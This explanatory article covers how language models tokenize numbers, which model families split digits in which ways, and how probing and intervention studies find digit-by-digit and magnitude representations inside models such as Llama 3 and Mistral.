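# How language models represent the digits of numbers, and how number tokenization affects arithmetic and probing

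## How do language models split numbers, and how can a number be read from inside them?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the input into units called tokens. It usually keeps a common English word as one token and splits a rare word into several. Depending on the model, the number 578 may be one token or three, and a seven-digit number may be three tokens or seven.

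How a tokenizer splits numbers affects how accurately a model does arithmetic. It also matters in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. A researcher looking for the number 578 among a model's internal values needs to know whether it is one token or three.

### Tokens and byte pair encoding

Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network stores one vector for each entry, called the token's embedding, and learns it during training. A token's embedding is not built from its spelling, so at the start of training the embeddings of "710" and "711" are as unrelated as those of any two words. The network has to learn any similarity between them from the text in which the tokens occur.

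Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which began as a compression method. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with a large body of text and a vocabulary of single characters (strictly, single bytes). It counts all pairs of neighbouring units, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and merges that pair wherever it occurs in the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

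Merging by frequency works reasonably well for words but badly for numbers, because the merges depend on which dates, prices and page numbers were common in the text. The tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a token for 710 but not for 711. Singh and Strouse mapped all the three-digit strings in that vocabulary and found nearly all multiples of ten, but no other clear structure. These gaps also affect how longer numbers are split. Tokenizers of that generation split 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1. A network cannot apply one addition procedure to such input, because a number's length does not determine where it is split. Some researchers worked around the problem by typing spaces or commas between the digits, which gave each digit its own token.

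### Three regular ways to cut a number

Newer tokenizers settle the treatment of digits in advance. Before byte pair encoding starts, a fixed rule splits the raw text into coarse segments, and no token can cross the boundary between two segments, as *TokEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating tokenizers, explains. A rule about digits at this stage therefore limits what the frequency counts can do. Three such rules are in use, and they cut the number 8302080 as follows:

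| Scheme | 8302080 becomes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single-digit tokenization | 8\|3\|0\|2\|0\|8\|0 | 7 |
| Three-digit tokenization, left-to-right grouping | 830\|208\|0 | 3 |
| Three-digit tokenization, right-to-left grouping | 8\|302\|080 | 3 |

Single-digit tokenization needs ten number tokens. Three-digit tokenization needs 1,110, according to the blog post *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024): 10 strings of one digit, 100 of two and 1,000 of three, including strings with leading zeros such as 080. The larger vocabulary shortens sequences and reduces the compute needed to run the model, but the network has to learn how more than a thousand symbols relate to one another, rather than ten.

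The two directions of grouping differ in place value. Under right-to-left grouping every chunk counts a power of 1,000:

8302080 = 8 × 1000² + 302 × 1000 + 80

Under left-to-right grouping the worth of a chunk depends on how long the whole number is:

8302080 = 830 × 10⁴ + 208 × 10 + 0

Adding a 5 to the end of 8302080 gives 83020805, which left-to-right grouping splits into 830|208|05. The token 830 is now worth ten times as much, because its last digit has moved from the ten-thousands place to the hundred-thousands place. Right-to-left grouping gives 83|020|805. These chunks also differ from those of the shorter number, but the last digit of each chunk is still in the units, thousands or millions place, and so on for longer numbers.

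Left-to-right grouping is simpler to program, because the tokenizer can scan from the start of a number and cut after every third digit. Users can override it by writing commas. No token in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabularies mixes digits with commas, so 8,302,080 has to break at the commas, which produces right-to-left groups. Singh and Strouse used this to compare both groupings within the same model, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added more accurately with right-to-left groups.

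*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as the reason for building right-to-left grouping into Trinity, a family of open models. The grouping was awkward to implement because a tokenizer must find the end of a number before it can place the first cut. The team first used a single search pattern that looked ahead, but it took minutes on single documents with very long strings of digits. They replaced it with three steps that cap each run at 510 digits, split off a leading group of one or two digits where needed, and cut the rest into threes.

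### Which models use which scheme

Papers on numerical reasoning seldom report how the models they test split numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) surveys 120 such papers from 2024 and 2025 and finds that only 11 mentioned it. Another 83 compared models that give each digit its own token with models that put several digits in one token, without noting the difference.

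For the same survey, they checked the public vocabulary files of common model families and recorded the largest integer that had its own token. This measure distinguishes single-digit from multi-digit vocabularies, but not regular chunks from the irregular pieces of plain byte pair encoding. Their multi-digit group includes both Llama 3 and GPT-J, an older open model that Singh and Strouse list under plain byte pair encoding.

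Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and the newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-4o's rule, which cuts digits into runs of one to three. The tokenizer comparison *TokSuite* (2025) lists Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer as splitting every digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 split numbers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent multilingual model, shows that developers still choose single digits for new tokenizers.

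It is less certain how Llama 4 splits numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an analysis of embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999, which would fit a vocabulary with one token for each number. This is weak evidence, though, because the same analysis includes GPT-2, whose number tokens are irregular.

Closed models are harder still to classify, and Baeumel and colleagues assign no category to those without public tokenizer documentation. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) provides indirect evidence that Google's Gemini models split numbers into single digits, because it states that they share the tokenizer of Gemma, Google's open family, which does this. Singh and Strouse reported that Anthropic's Claude 2.1, from 2023, used plain byte pair encoding, but that version is too old to show how current versions split numbers.

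| Model family | How it splits numbers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 | Up to three digits, left to right | Baeumel and colleagues; Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | Probably up to three digits | Fu and colleagues, by implication |
| GPT-4o | Up to three digits, left to right | *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* |
| gpt-oss | Up to three digits, left to right | Dutulescu and colleagues |
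| DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-digit tokens | Baeumel and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | Multi-digit tokens | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | Mainly groups of three digits | *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* |
| Phi-4 | Multi-digit tokens | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Arcee Trinity | Up to three digits, right to left | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Qwen, up to 2.5 | Single digits | Baeumel and colleagues |
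| Qwen3 | Single digits | *TokSuite* |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Single digits | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Mistral | Single digits | Baeumel and colleagues; *TokSuite* |
| LLM-jp-4 | Single digits | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
| Gemini | Single digits, if it shares Gemma's tokenizer | *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* |
| Claude, current versions | Not public | – |

Different versions of a model family can split numbers differently. Llama 2 and Phi-3 used single digits, but their successors do not. DeepSeek's earlier mathematics and coding models also used single digits, unlike DeepSeek-R1. Even knowing a tokenizer's splitting rule may not be enough to tell how it splits numbers. *TokEval* describes a tokenizer with GPT-4o's rule, which permits groups of three digits, but the only number tokens in its vocabulary were the ten single digits. Its developers had built the vocabulary with a method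 other than byte pair encoding, and that method kept no multi-digit strings. A reliable way to check is to run a few numbers through the tokenizer.

### Layers and hidden states

After the tokenizer splits the text, each token's embedding enters a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, which recurs in this literature, has 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, partly using information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. In the models in the table, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier tokens.

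In next-token prediction, the network converts the final hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to predict the next one.

Baeumel and colleagues give the example prompt 347 + 231 =. A model with single-digit tokens reads it as eight tokens and writes the answer in three passes, as 5, 7 and 8. Llama 3 reads it as four tokens and writes 578 in one pass. So at the equals sign, Llama 3 has to produce the whole answer, while the single-digit model has to produce only the 5.

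### What a probe can show

A hidden state is a list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers can't read a digit from it directly. Instead, they train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the digit from the hidden state, without changing the language model.

The most common kind is the linear probe. For a digit it has ten weight vectors **w**₀ to **w**₉ and ten constants b₀ to b₉, one pair for each possible answer. Given a hidden state **h**, it computes ten scores,

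s_k = **w**_k · **h** + b_k,

and its prediction is the k with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights on hidden states for which the researcher already knows the digit. A separate probe for the tens, another for the hundreds and so on can then recover a whole number. Because a linear probe can only weigh and add the entries of the vector, its success means that the digit lies in the hidden state in a fairly accessible form.

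The test has to use examples that were not in the probe's training data. Hidden states in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, and there are only 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999. With more entries than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even randomly assigned digits, so a perfect score on the training numbers is not evidence that the hidden states represent the real digits.

Fu and colleagues guard against this with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the numbers into ten parts, train the probe on nine and test it on the tenth, until each part has served as the test. They also correct for lucky guesses. With T equally common classes, chance accuracy is 1/T, and their measure, Cohen's κ, is

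κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the last digit of a number T is 10. Probes on the embeddings of a 300-million-parameter model that they trained on ordinary text reached a κ of about 0.85, which corresponds to roughly 87% of last digits correct.

It also matters which data a researcher holds out for testing. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on small models that add three-digit numbers, using 4,000 addition problems for training and 1,000 for testing. The test problems were new to the probe, but most of their answers had already appeared in training, because the 4,000 training problems had only 1,000 possible answers. Testing whether a probe works on new numbers, and not just new problems, requires holding out the numbers themselves.

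Even a well-tested probe shows only that information can be decoded from a hidden state, and the model may never use that information. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an example from Cacioli's earlier work, in which the size of a number shaped the geometry of hidden states at every layer but had a causal role only at the early ones. A probe at a late layer would have decoded the number's size even though that information no longer affected the output there.

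Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the hidden state during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Cacioli trained a probe to separate numbers below ten from the rest, pushed hidden states along the probe's direction, and measured how the model's confidence in comparing two numbers changed. He also pushed them equally far in ten random directions for comparison, because any large enough disturbance may alter the output.

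A probe can also do some of the computation itself. At the equals sign in 347 + 231 =, the model's activations may contain both numbers, and a flexible enough probe could learn to add them. Baeumel and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their results. A probe with an extra non-linear layer found later digits of the answer at a model's middle layers, but a linear probe found nothing there, and the signal was gone at the final layer.

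A probe's failure to find a digit also doesn't prove that the digit is absent. In the same study, one group of models wrote their answers as whole three-digit tokens and got about 85% right. Probes for digits in a circular arrangement could not recover the answers from these models. Since the models were producing the answers, they must have represented them in some other form.

How a model splits numbers affects what we can conclude from a successful probe. If each digit has its own token, a probe that finds a 7 at that digit's position has mostly identified the token. Llama 3 treats 578 as a single token, so if a probe finds separate digits inside the model, the network must have learned to represent them. For this reason, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models add and subtract digit by digit, concentrates on models whose tokens can contain several digits.

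### Choosing a token, a layer and a format

To read a number from a model, a researcher has to choose a token, a layer and a format. For example, Llama 3 8B receives 8302080 as 830|208|0. The hidden state at 830 can contain the first three digits, but it cannot show that they stand for 8.3 million, because the model has not yet processed the rest of the number. Only the hidden state at the last token, 0, could contain the whole number, and it takes an experiment to find out whether it does. In a model that gives each digit its own token, the last token is the seventh. Cacioli notes that Mistral and Phi-3.5 also put a separate token for the space in front of a number, so even 9 takes up two positions.

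Llama 3 8B has 33 vectors for each token, counting the embedding and one hidden state per layer. The number 8302080 is split into three tokens, so there are 99 vectors to probe, and a digit that a probe can decode from one of them may not be decodable from another.

The format is what the probe has to predict, which may be a separate digit for each place, an angle on a circle that stands for a digit, or the size of the whole number. These formats can give very different impressions of the same hidden state. An estimate of 8302080 that is off by only 0.1% is wrong by about 8,300, enough to make the last four digits unreliable. Digit probes can get six of the seven digits right and still be off by millions if the first digit is wrong.

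## Do models hold a number as separate decimal digits?

A model's mistakes are one clue to how it stores numbers. If it stored them as points on a continuous scale, its wrong answers to a sum that equals 833 would tend to be close, such as 831 or 834. If it stored each digit separately, it could get just one digit wrong and answer 633 or 823. Levy and Geva (2025) started from this contrast in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, then looked for the digits inside two models. Their paper is the main evidence that models store numbers digit by digit.

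### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. GPT-4o made too few mistakes on such short sums, so they gave it sums of 15 or more numbers. Most of its wrong answers were also off by multiples of 10, and with longer numbers, some were off by multiples of 100 and 1,000.

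These errors could arise in the calculation rather than in storage. The units column of seven numbers can add up to as much as 63, so the carry can be as large as 6. A model that gets the carry wrong will be off by exactly 10, 20 or more, even if it has stored every number correctly. But a model that makes this mistake is adding in columns, so it must have the digits in some form. The model might instead work out the last digit exactly and only estimate the size of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* cites earlier work that found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. That would explain errors of 10 or 20, but it is harder to explain errors of exactly 100 this way, because they leave the tens digit correct too.

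In a second test, Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. If it compared sizes, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. The rates are not quite equal, but the pairs with the largest gaps had the highest error rate, the opposite of what we would expect if Llama compared sizes.

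### Reading a digit from an angle

To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva trained circular probes. A circular probe multiplies the hidden state **h** by a matrix **P** with two rows. The result is a pair of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane. For a digit t in base b, the target point is

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)),

so the possible digits lie at equal distances around a circle. Training finds the matrix that minimises the squared distance between **Ph** and the target, summed over all the training numbers. Each layer, base and place has its own matrix. To read a digit, the probe takes the angle of the point **Ph** and converts it back:

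digit = (b / 2π) × angle(**Ph**).

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart. The tens digit of 375 is 7, so its target angle is 7 × 36° = 252°, and its target point is (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe maps a hidden state to the point (−0.25, −0.90), the angle is about 254.5° and the formula gives 7.07, which rounds to 7. The probe can be off by almost 18° in either direction and still return the right digit.

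This probe is more constrained than a linear probe with ten weight vectors for each digit. It works only if the hidden states for 0 to 9 lie in order around a circle in some plane, with 9 next to 0. Levy and Geva had some reason to expect this, because when they plotted the hidden states of the numbers 0 to 999 along their two main directions of variation, the numbers formed two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the full range. They also tried linear probes, which showed similar trends but predicted the numbers less accurately.

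For the main experiment, they gave each model the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time with no other text, and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They trained the probes on 1,800 of these numbers and tested them on the other 200.

Levy and Geva chose two models that split numbers differently. Llama 3 8B splits 1375 into 137|5, and Mistral 7B splits it into four single digits. In both models the last token often contains only the units digit, so its hidden state can hold the other digits only if the model has copied them from earlier positions. Accuracy was low in the first few layers, before this copying was complete, so they averaged their results from layer 3 onwards.

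On average, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. If errors across four digits were independent, that would mean about 98% accuracy per digit. At the best layer, the probes got every digit right 96% of the time for Llama and 100% for Mistral.

The Llama result is more informative than the Mistral result because Llama's tokens hold up to three digits each. Mistral's tokenizer already separates the digits, so its result shows that the model gathered them at the last position in the same circular form.

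Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty". They had trained the probes only on numerals. Accuracy varied with the layer, but at layer 14 the probes decoded 68.6% of the words correctly. This suggests that the model converts numerals and number words into a partly shared form.

A circular probe does not find a circle in every model. Fu and colleagues trained one to read the last digit from the number embeddings of two small models. Its accuracy on test numbers was 84% in a model that had learned to add nine-digit numbers, but 11% in a model that had learned only three-digit addition, where chance is 10%.

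### Other bases as a control

Levy and Geva repeated the experiment in 14 other bases. The probe used the same hidden states to predict each number's digits in the new base. The table gives the share of test numbers for which it predicted every digit correctly.

| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
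| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
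| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Levy and Geva conclude that models store digits rather than values, mainly because the probe did well in base 10 but poorly in base 2000 (the last row). In base 2000, every number below 2,000 is a single digit, so the probe has to recover the whole value from one angle. On average, it was correct in under 1% of cases.

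The two tasks are not equally hard, however. The circle for base 2000 has 2,000 positions, only 0.18° apart, so the probe has to be accurate to within 0.09°. In base 10 the allowed error is 200 times as large, at 18°. A probe with an error of 1° would read every decimal digit correctly, but in base 2000 it would get the number wrong, though only by 5 or 6. The base-10 reading also combines four angles, while the base-2000 reading uses one.

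The low score therefore shows that one angle does not give the exact value. The model may still hold an approximate value, or an exact one in another form. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), for example, reports that probes based on sine waves decode numbers well in six models.

Bases close to ten are a better control. In bases 9 and 11, 1,999 also has four digits, and the probe has a similar margin for error (20° in base 9 and about 16° in base 11). Average accuracy in these bases was between 7% and 12%. It should have been nearly as high as in base ten if circular probes could extract almost any regular pattern from 4,096 entries. Accuracy was no better in bases 13 and 14, which need only three correct digits.

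Base 5 is the exception, with averages of 67% and 72%. Levy and Geva point this out without explaining it, but a likely reason is that 5 divides 10. The last digit of a number in base 5 therefore depends only on its last decimal digit, and the second-to-last depends only on its last two decimal digits. If t is the tens digit and u the units digit, the second-to-last base-5 digit is the remainder when 2t is divided by 5, or when 2t + 1 is divided by 5 if u is 5 or more. A hidden state that holds decimal digits thus contains much of what a base-5 probe needs. Base 2 has the same advantage because 2 also divides 10, but a base-2 probe has to get up to eleven digits right at once.

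Levy and Geva also suggest that separate digits might help a model tolerate small errors. A 1% error on a continuous scale turns 120 into 121, whereas an error of 1% of a full turn on a digit circle is only 3.6°, too little to change the digit. They attribute the use of base ten to the models' training text.

### Flipping one digit

High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the digits. To test whether Llama uses them, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with the same number, and changed one digit in its hidden state.

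They reversed the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane of the two directions the probe had learned for that digit. This turns the angle by 180°, or five digit steps. For the tens digit of 375, the angle moves from 252° to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for 2. If the model relies on this angle, it should answer 325.

They did this at layer 3, for each digit of every number from 0 to 999. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Including answers where the flipped digit was off by about one step, the rates were 47%, 50% and 50%.

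The exact rates are low, but well above the baselines. Levy and Geva's similar intervention, which treated the number as a position along a straight line, produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time.

The rates for close answers are harder to interpret because the range that counts as close depends on the digit's place. One step in the hundreds digit is 100, so about a fifth of the numbers below 1,000 would count as close to the target. The share is about 2% for the tens digit and well under 1% for the units digit. The 50% rate for the units digit is therefore much stronger evidence than the 47% rate for the hundreds digit.

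The intervention was also very strong. When Levy and Geva put the reversed part back, they multiplied it by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model might hold the number in several forms, and that a stronger signal would make it rely more on this one. A change that large takes the hidden state far outside its normal range. Neither baseline was an equally strong push in a random direction, which Cacioli used as a control in the work on number comparison.

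Levy and Geva conclude that the circular digits have some causal role, but do not conclude that the model holds numbers only in this form. Before layer 3, information may also have moved to other token positions, where the intervention could not affect it.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

*Modular Arithmetic*, published in December 2025 by Baeumel, van Genabith, Ostermann and two co-authors, examines whether models also work digit by digit when they calculate, which is harder than copying a number. The team studied addition and subtraction in four models. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B read and write a three-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2 9B uses one token per digit.

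They looked at the models' neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that processes each token position separately. Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons per layer. A neuron's activation is a single number that determines how much of its own fixed vector the neuron adds to the hidden state.

To find neurons that deal with one place, the team ran 1,000 addition problems through each model and sorted them by the pair of digits in that place. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both have the pair 7 and 1 in the units. A neuron that helps to add the units should respond similarly to both problems, and differently to problems with other units digits. The Fisher score measures this:

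F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

Here c runs over the digit pairs, n_c is the number of problems with that pair, and μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them. The overall mean is μ. The numerator measures how much the activation varies between digit pairs, and the denominator measures how much it varies among problems with the same pair. A score of F means that the digits in that place account for F / (1 + F) of the neuron's variation, so a score of 1 means they account for half.

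Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the "circuit" for that place, and the team tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such scores. Without carries, there are 55 possible pairs of units digits, so in 1,000 problems a neuron unrelated to the units would score only about 0.06 on average.

*Modular Arithmetic* then tests the circuits by swapping activations between two problems. In one example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578. The researchers replace the units circuit's activations at the equals sign with those from 261 + 512 = 773 and leave all other neurons unchanged. If the circuit produces only the units digit, the model should answer 573, with the 5 and 7 from its own problem and the 3 from the other.

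The test used 400 pairs of problems for each operation. The two problems in each pair shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. The first operand differed in 200 pairs, and the second differed in the other 200. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers swapped activations from layer 15 or 16 up to layer 24, starting where information about the operands reaches the equals sign. The table shows how often the swap changed the model's answer to exactly the intended number when the second operand differed.

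| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

When the first operand differed instead, the rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team reports results at the threshold that worked best for each circuit.

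The changes in probability show how well the swaps targeted one digit. Each of the answer's three digits can come from either problem, so there are eight possible combinations. Swapping the hundreds circuit in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended combination from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other combination gained more than about 5 percentage points. Swapping the units circuit was less precise, because the intended combination gained 31 points but the combination with both the tens and the units from the other problem also gained 11.

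After the units swap, the original answer lost 79 points of probability, but the other seven combinations together gained only 49. The remaining 30 points went to outputs outside the eight possible combinations of the two correct answers' digits. So the swap changed the chosen digit more than the others, but it also disrupted the calculation.

### How large the circuits are

In Llama 3 8B, the three addition circuits together contain an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer studied, so they are not small, specialised groups. Many of these neurons may only reflect the digits and have little effect on the answer, because the Fisher score measures how a neuron responds rather than how it affects the output.

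*Modular Arithmetic* treats the small overlap between the circuits, below 2% at thresholds of 0.7 and above, as a first sign that the model handles each place separately. But the small overlap follows partly from how the team selected the neurons, so the swaps are better evidence of separation. In carry-free problems, the digits in one place are independent of those in another, so the shares of a neuron's variation that they explain cannot add up to more than 100%. At a threshold of 0.7, each place has to explain at least 41%, so a neuron could belong to two circuits only if two places together explained more than four-fifths of its variation. At scores above 1, overlap is practically impossible.

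*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in models such as Llama 3 8B as a "bag of heuristics". In this account, single neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each makes matching answers slightly more likely. *Modular Arithmetic* found similar patterns among its highest-scoring neurons, usually in the expected circuit. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation, but the comparison was small and informal, and a range such as 150 to 180 does not match any single decimal digit.

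Nikankin and colleagues also needed far fewer neurons. They ranked neurons by their effect on the output and kept about 200 (1.5%) in each middle and late layer. When they fixed the rest at their average activations, the model still favoured the correct answers. Both studies found that addition and subtraction rely on partly different neurons.

### What happens to carries

*Modular Arithmetic* leaves carries out of its main experiments, because a carry makes one digit of the answer depend on another place. A separate test on Llama 3 8B swapped in activations from problems that did have a carry. The model worked on 347 + 231 = 578 while the units circuit received activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the model should answer 582. If it produced only the digit, the answer should be 572.

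The probability of answers like 572 rose most. Similarly, activations for 4 + 8 in the tens circuit raised the probability of answers like 528 more than that of answers like 628. The team concludes that the model probably computes carries by a separate mechanism.

This conclusion depends on how they chose the neurons. They selected the circuits on problems without carries, where a neuron that detects carries would have had nothing to respond to and so would probably have scored low. The swap also left the original operands in place, so any other neurons that compute the carry directly from the operands would still have received 7 and 1, which produce no carry.

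*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives further evidence that information about carries is present alongside the digits. It examines hidden states in sums of several numbers, where the model writes the answer one digit at a time. The states form ten groups according to the correct digit, and within each group they form smaller bands according to the carry from the place to the right. The ten groups are expected just before the model writes a digit, but the bands mean that the hidden state still contains the carry after the model has, in effect, added it.

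### The exception of Gemma 2

The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* states that the circuits exist "independently of model size and of tokenization strategy". The results for Gemma 2 9B, in an appendix, only partly support this claim.

At the equals sign, Gemma 2 has a hundreds circuit and a tens circuit, but no neurons pass the threshold for the units. The hundreds circuit takes up between 70% and 90% of the neurons in each layer from layer 28, where the operand information arrives, to the last layer. The tens circuit is large from layer 28 to layer 31, then shrinks sharply. Swapping the hundreds circuit moved the first digit to the intended value very reliably, with gains of about 87 to 92 percentage points. The team calls this test somewhat trivial because it replaced most of the neurons in each layer.

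The team's explanation, which Baeumel and colleagues developed in 2026, is that Gemma 2 has to write only the first digit at this point, while Llama 3 has to write the whole answer. On this account, Gemma 2 works on one digit at a time and does not need parallel circuits. The short-lived tens circuit may help determine whether a carry will change the first digit.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. It uses a circular probe on a Gemma model to recover the first digit of a three-digit result, with high accuracy in the deeper layers.

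The Gemma 2 result is compatible with Levy and Geva's finding in Mistral, which also uses single-digit tokens. Levy and Geva probed a number the model had just read, and all of its digits were available at the last token, while *Modular Arithmetic* looked for an answer the model had yet to write. Models with either kind of token appear to hold the numbers they read as decimal digits. Researchers have so far found separate circuits that produce all the digits of an answer at once only in models that write the answer as one token.

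### Separate digits or overlapping cycles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a much smaller group of neurons that does most of the addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model combines the two operands in layer 18, at the last token. There, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, write to the part of the hidden state that holds the sum. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

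The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in regular cycles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds to the hidden state a vector whose angle gives the sum's position in the cycle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles in the period-10 and period-20 cycles both stand for 2, because 22 is 2 more than a multiple of 10 and of 20. The two neurons with a period of 2 separate odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers.

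The same neurons are active when the model works out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Unexpectedly, the probability of 114 also rose. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds place in questions about months, because the sums are always small. If so, the model can handle the hundreds separately from the last two digits.

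The cycles make the case for a separate tens digit less clear. A cycle with period 10 represents exactly the units digit, but one with period 100 represents the tens and units together. On a circle with 100 evenly spaced positions, 79 is next to 80, which has a different tens digit, and nine steps from 70, which has the same tens digit.

A circular probe for the tens digit could also succeed on a circle with a period of 100. Each unit moves the angle by 3.6°, so the numbers from 70 to 79 cover an arc of 32.4°. If the probe lines up the middle of that arc with the target angle for 7, all ten numbers fall within 16.2° of the target, and the probe allows 18°. The digit flip can't distinguish the two possibilities either. Turning the circle by 180° adds 50 to the last two digits without carrying, so 375 becomes 325, the same result as changing a separate tens digit from 7 to 2.

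The pattern of errors could show whether the model stores the tens digit separately or the probe infers it from a cycle of 100. If the probe relies on the cycle, numbers such as 370 and 379 are less than 2° from the point where it would return the wrong tens digit, while 375 is near the middle of the range for 7. A little noise should then cause many more errors at 370 and 379 than at 375. If the model stores the 7 separately, the units digit should make no such difference. Levy and Geva report how often their probes were wrong, but not for which numbers.

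## Do models also hold the value of the whole number?

A model that stored 578 only as the separate digits 5, 7 and 8 would have to combine them whenever it needed the number's size, for example to judge whether a price is reasonable. Several groups have looked for the size itself in hidden states, and most report finding it. Their results are compatible with a digit code, and a probe could have produced some of them from the digits alone.

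### Probes for magnitude

The simplest probe for a number's size, or magnitude, is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. Because numbers in text range from single digits to billions, researchers usually train it to predict the logarithm:

log₂ x ≈ **w** · **h** + b.

When a probe predicts the logarithm of a number, an error of a given size in the logarithm is always the same percentage of the number. Researchers usually train the probe with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

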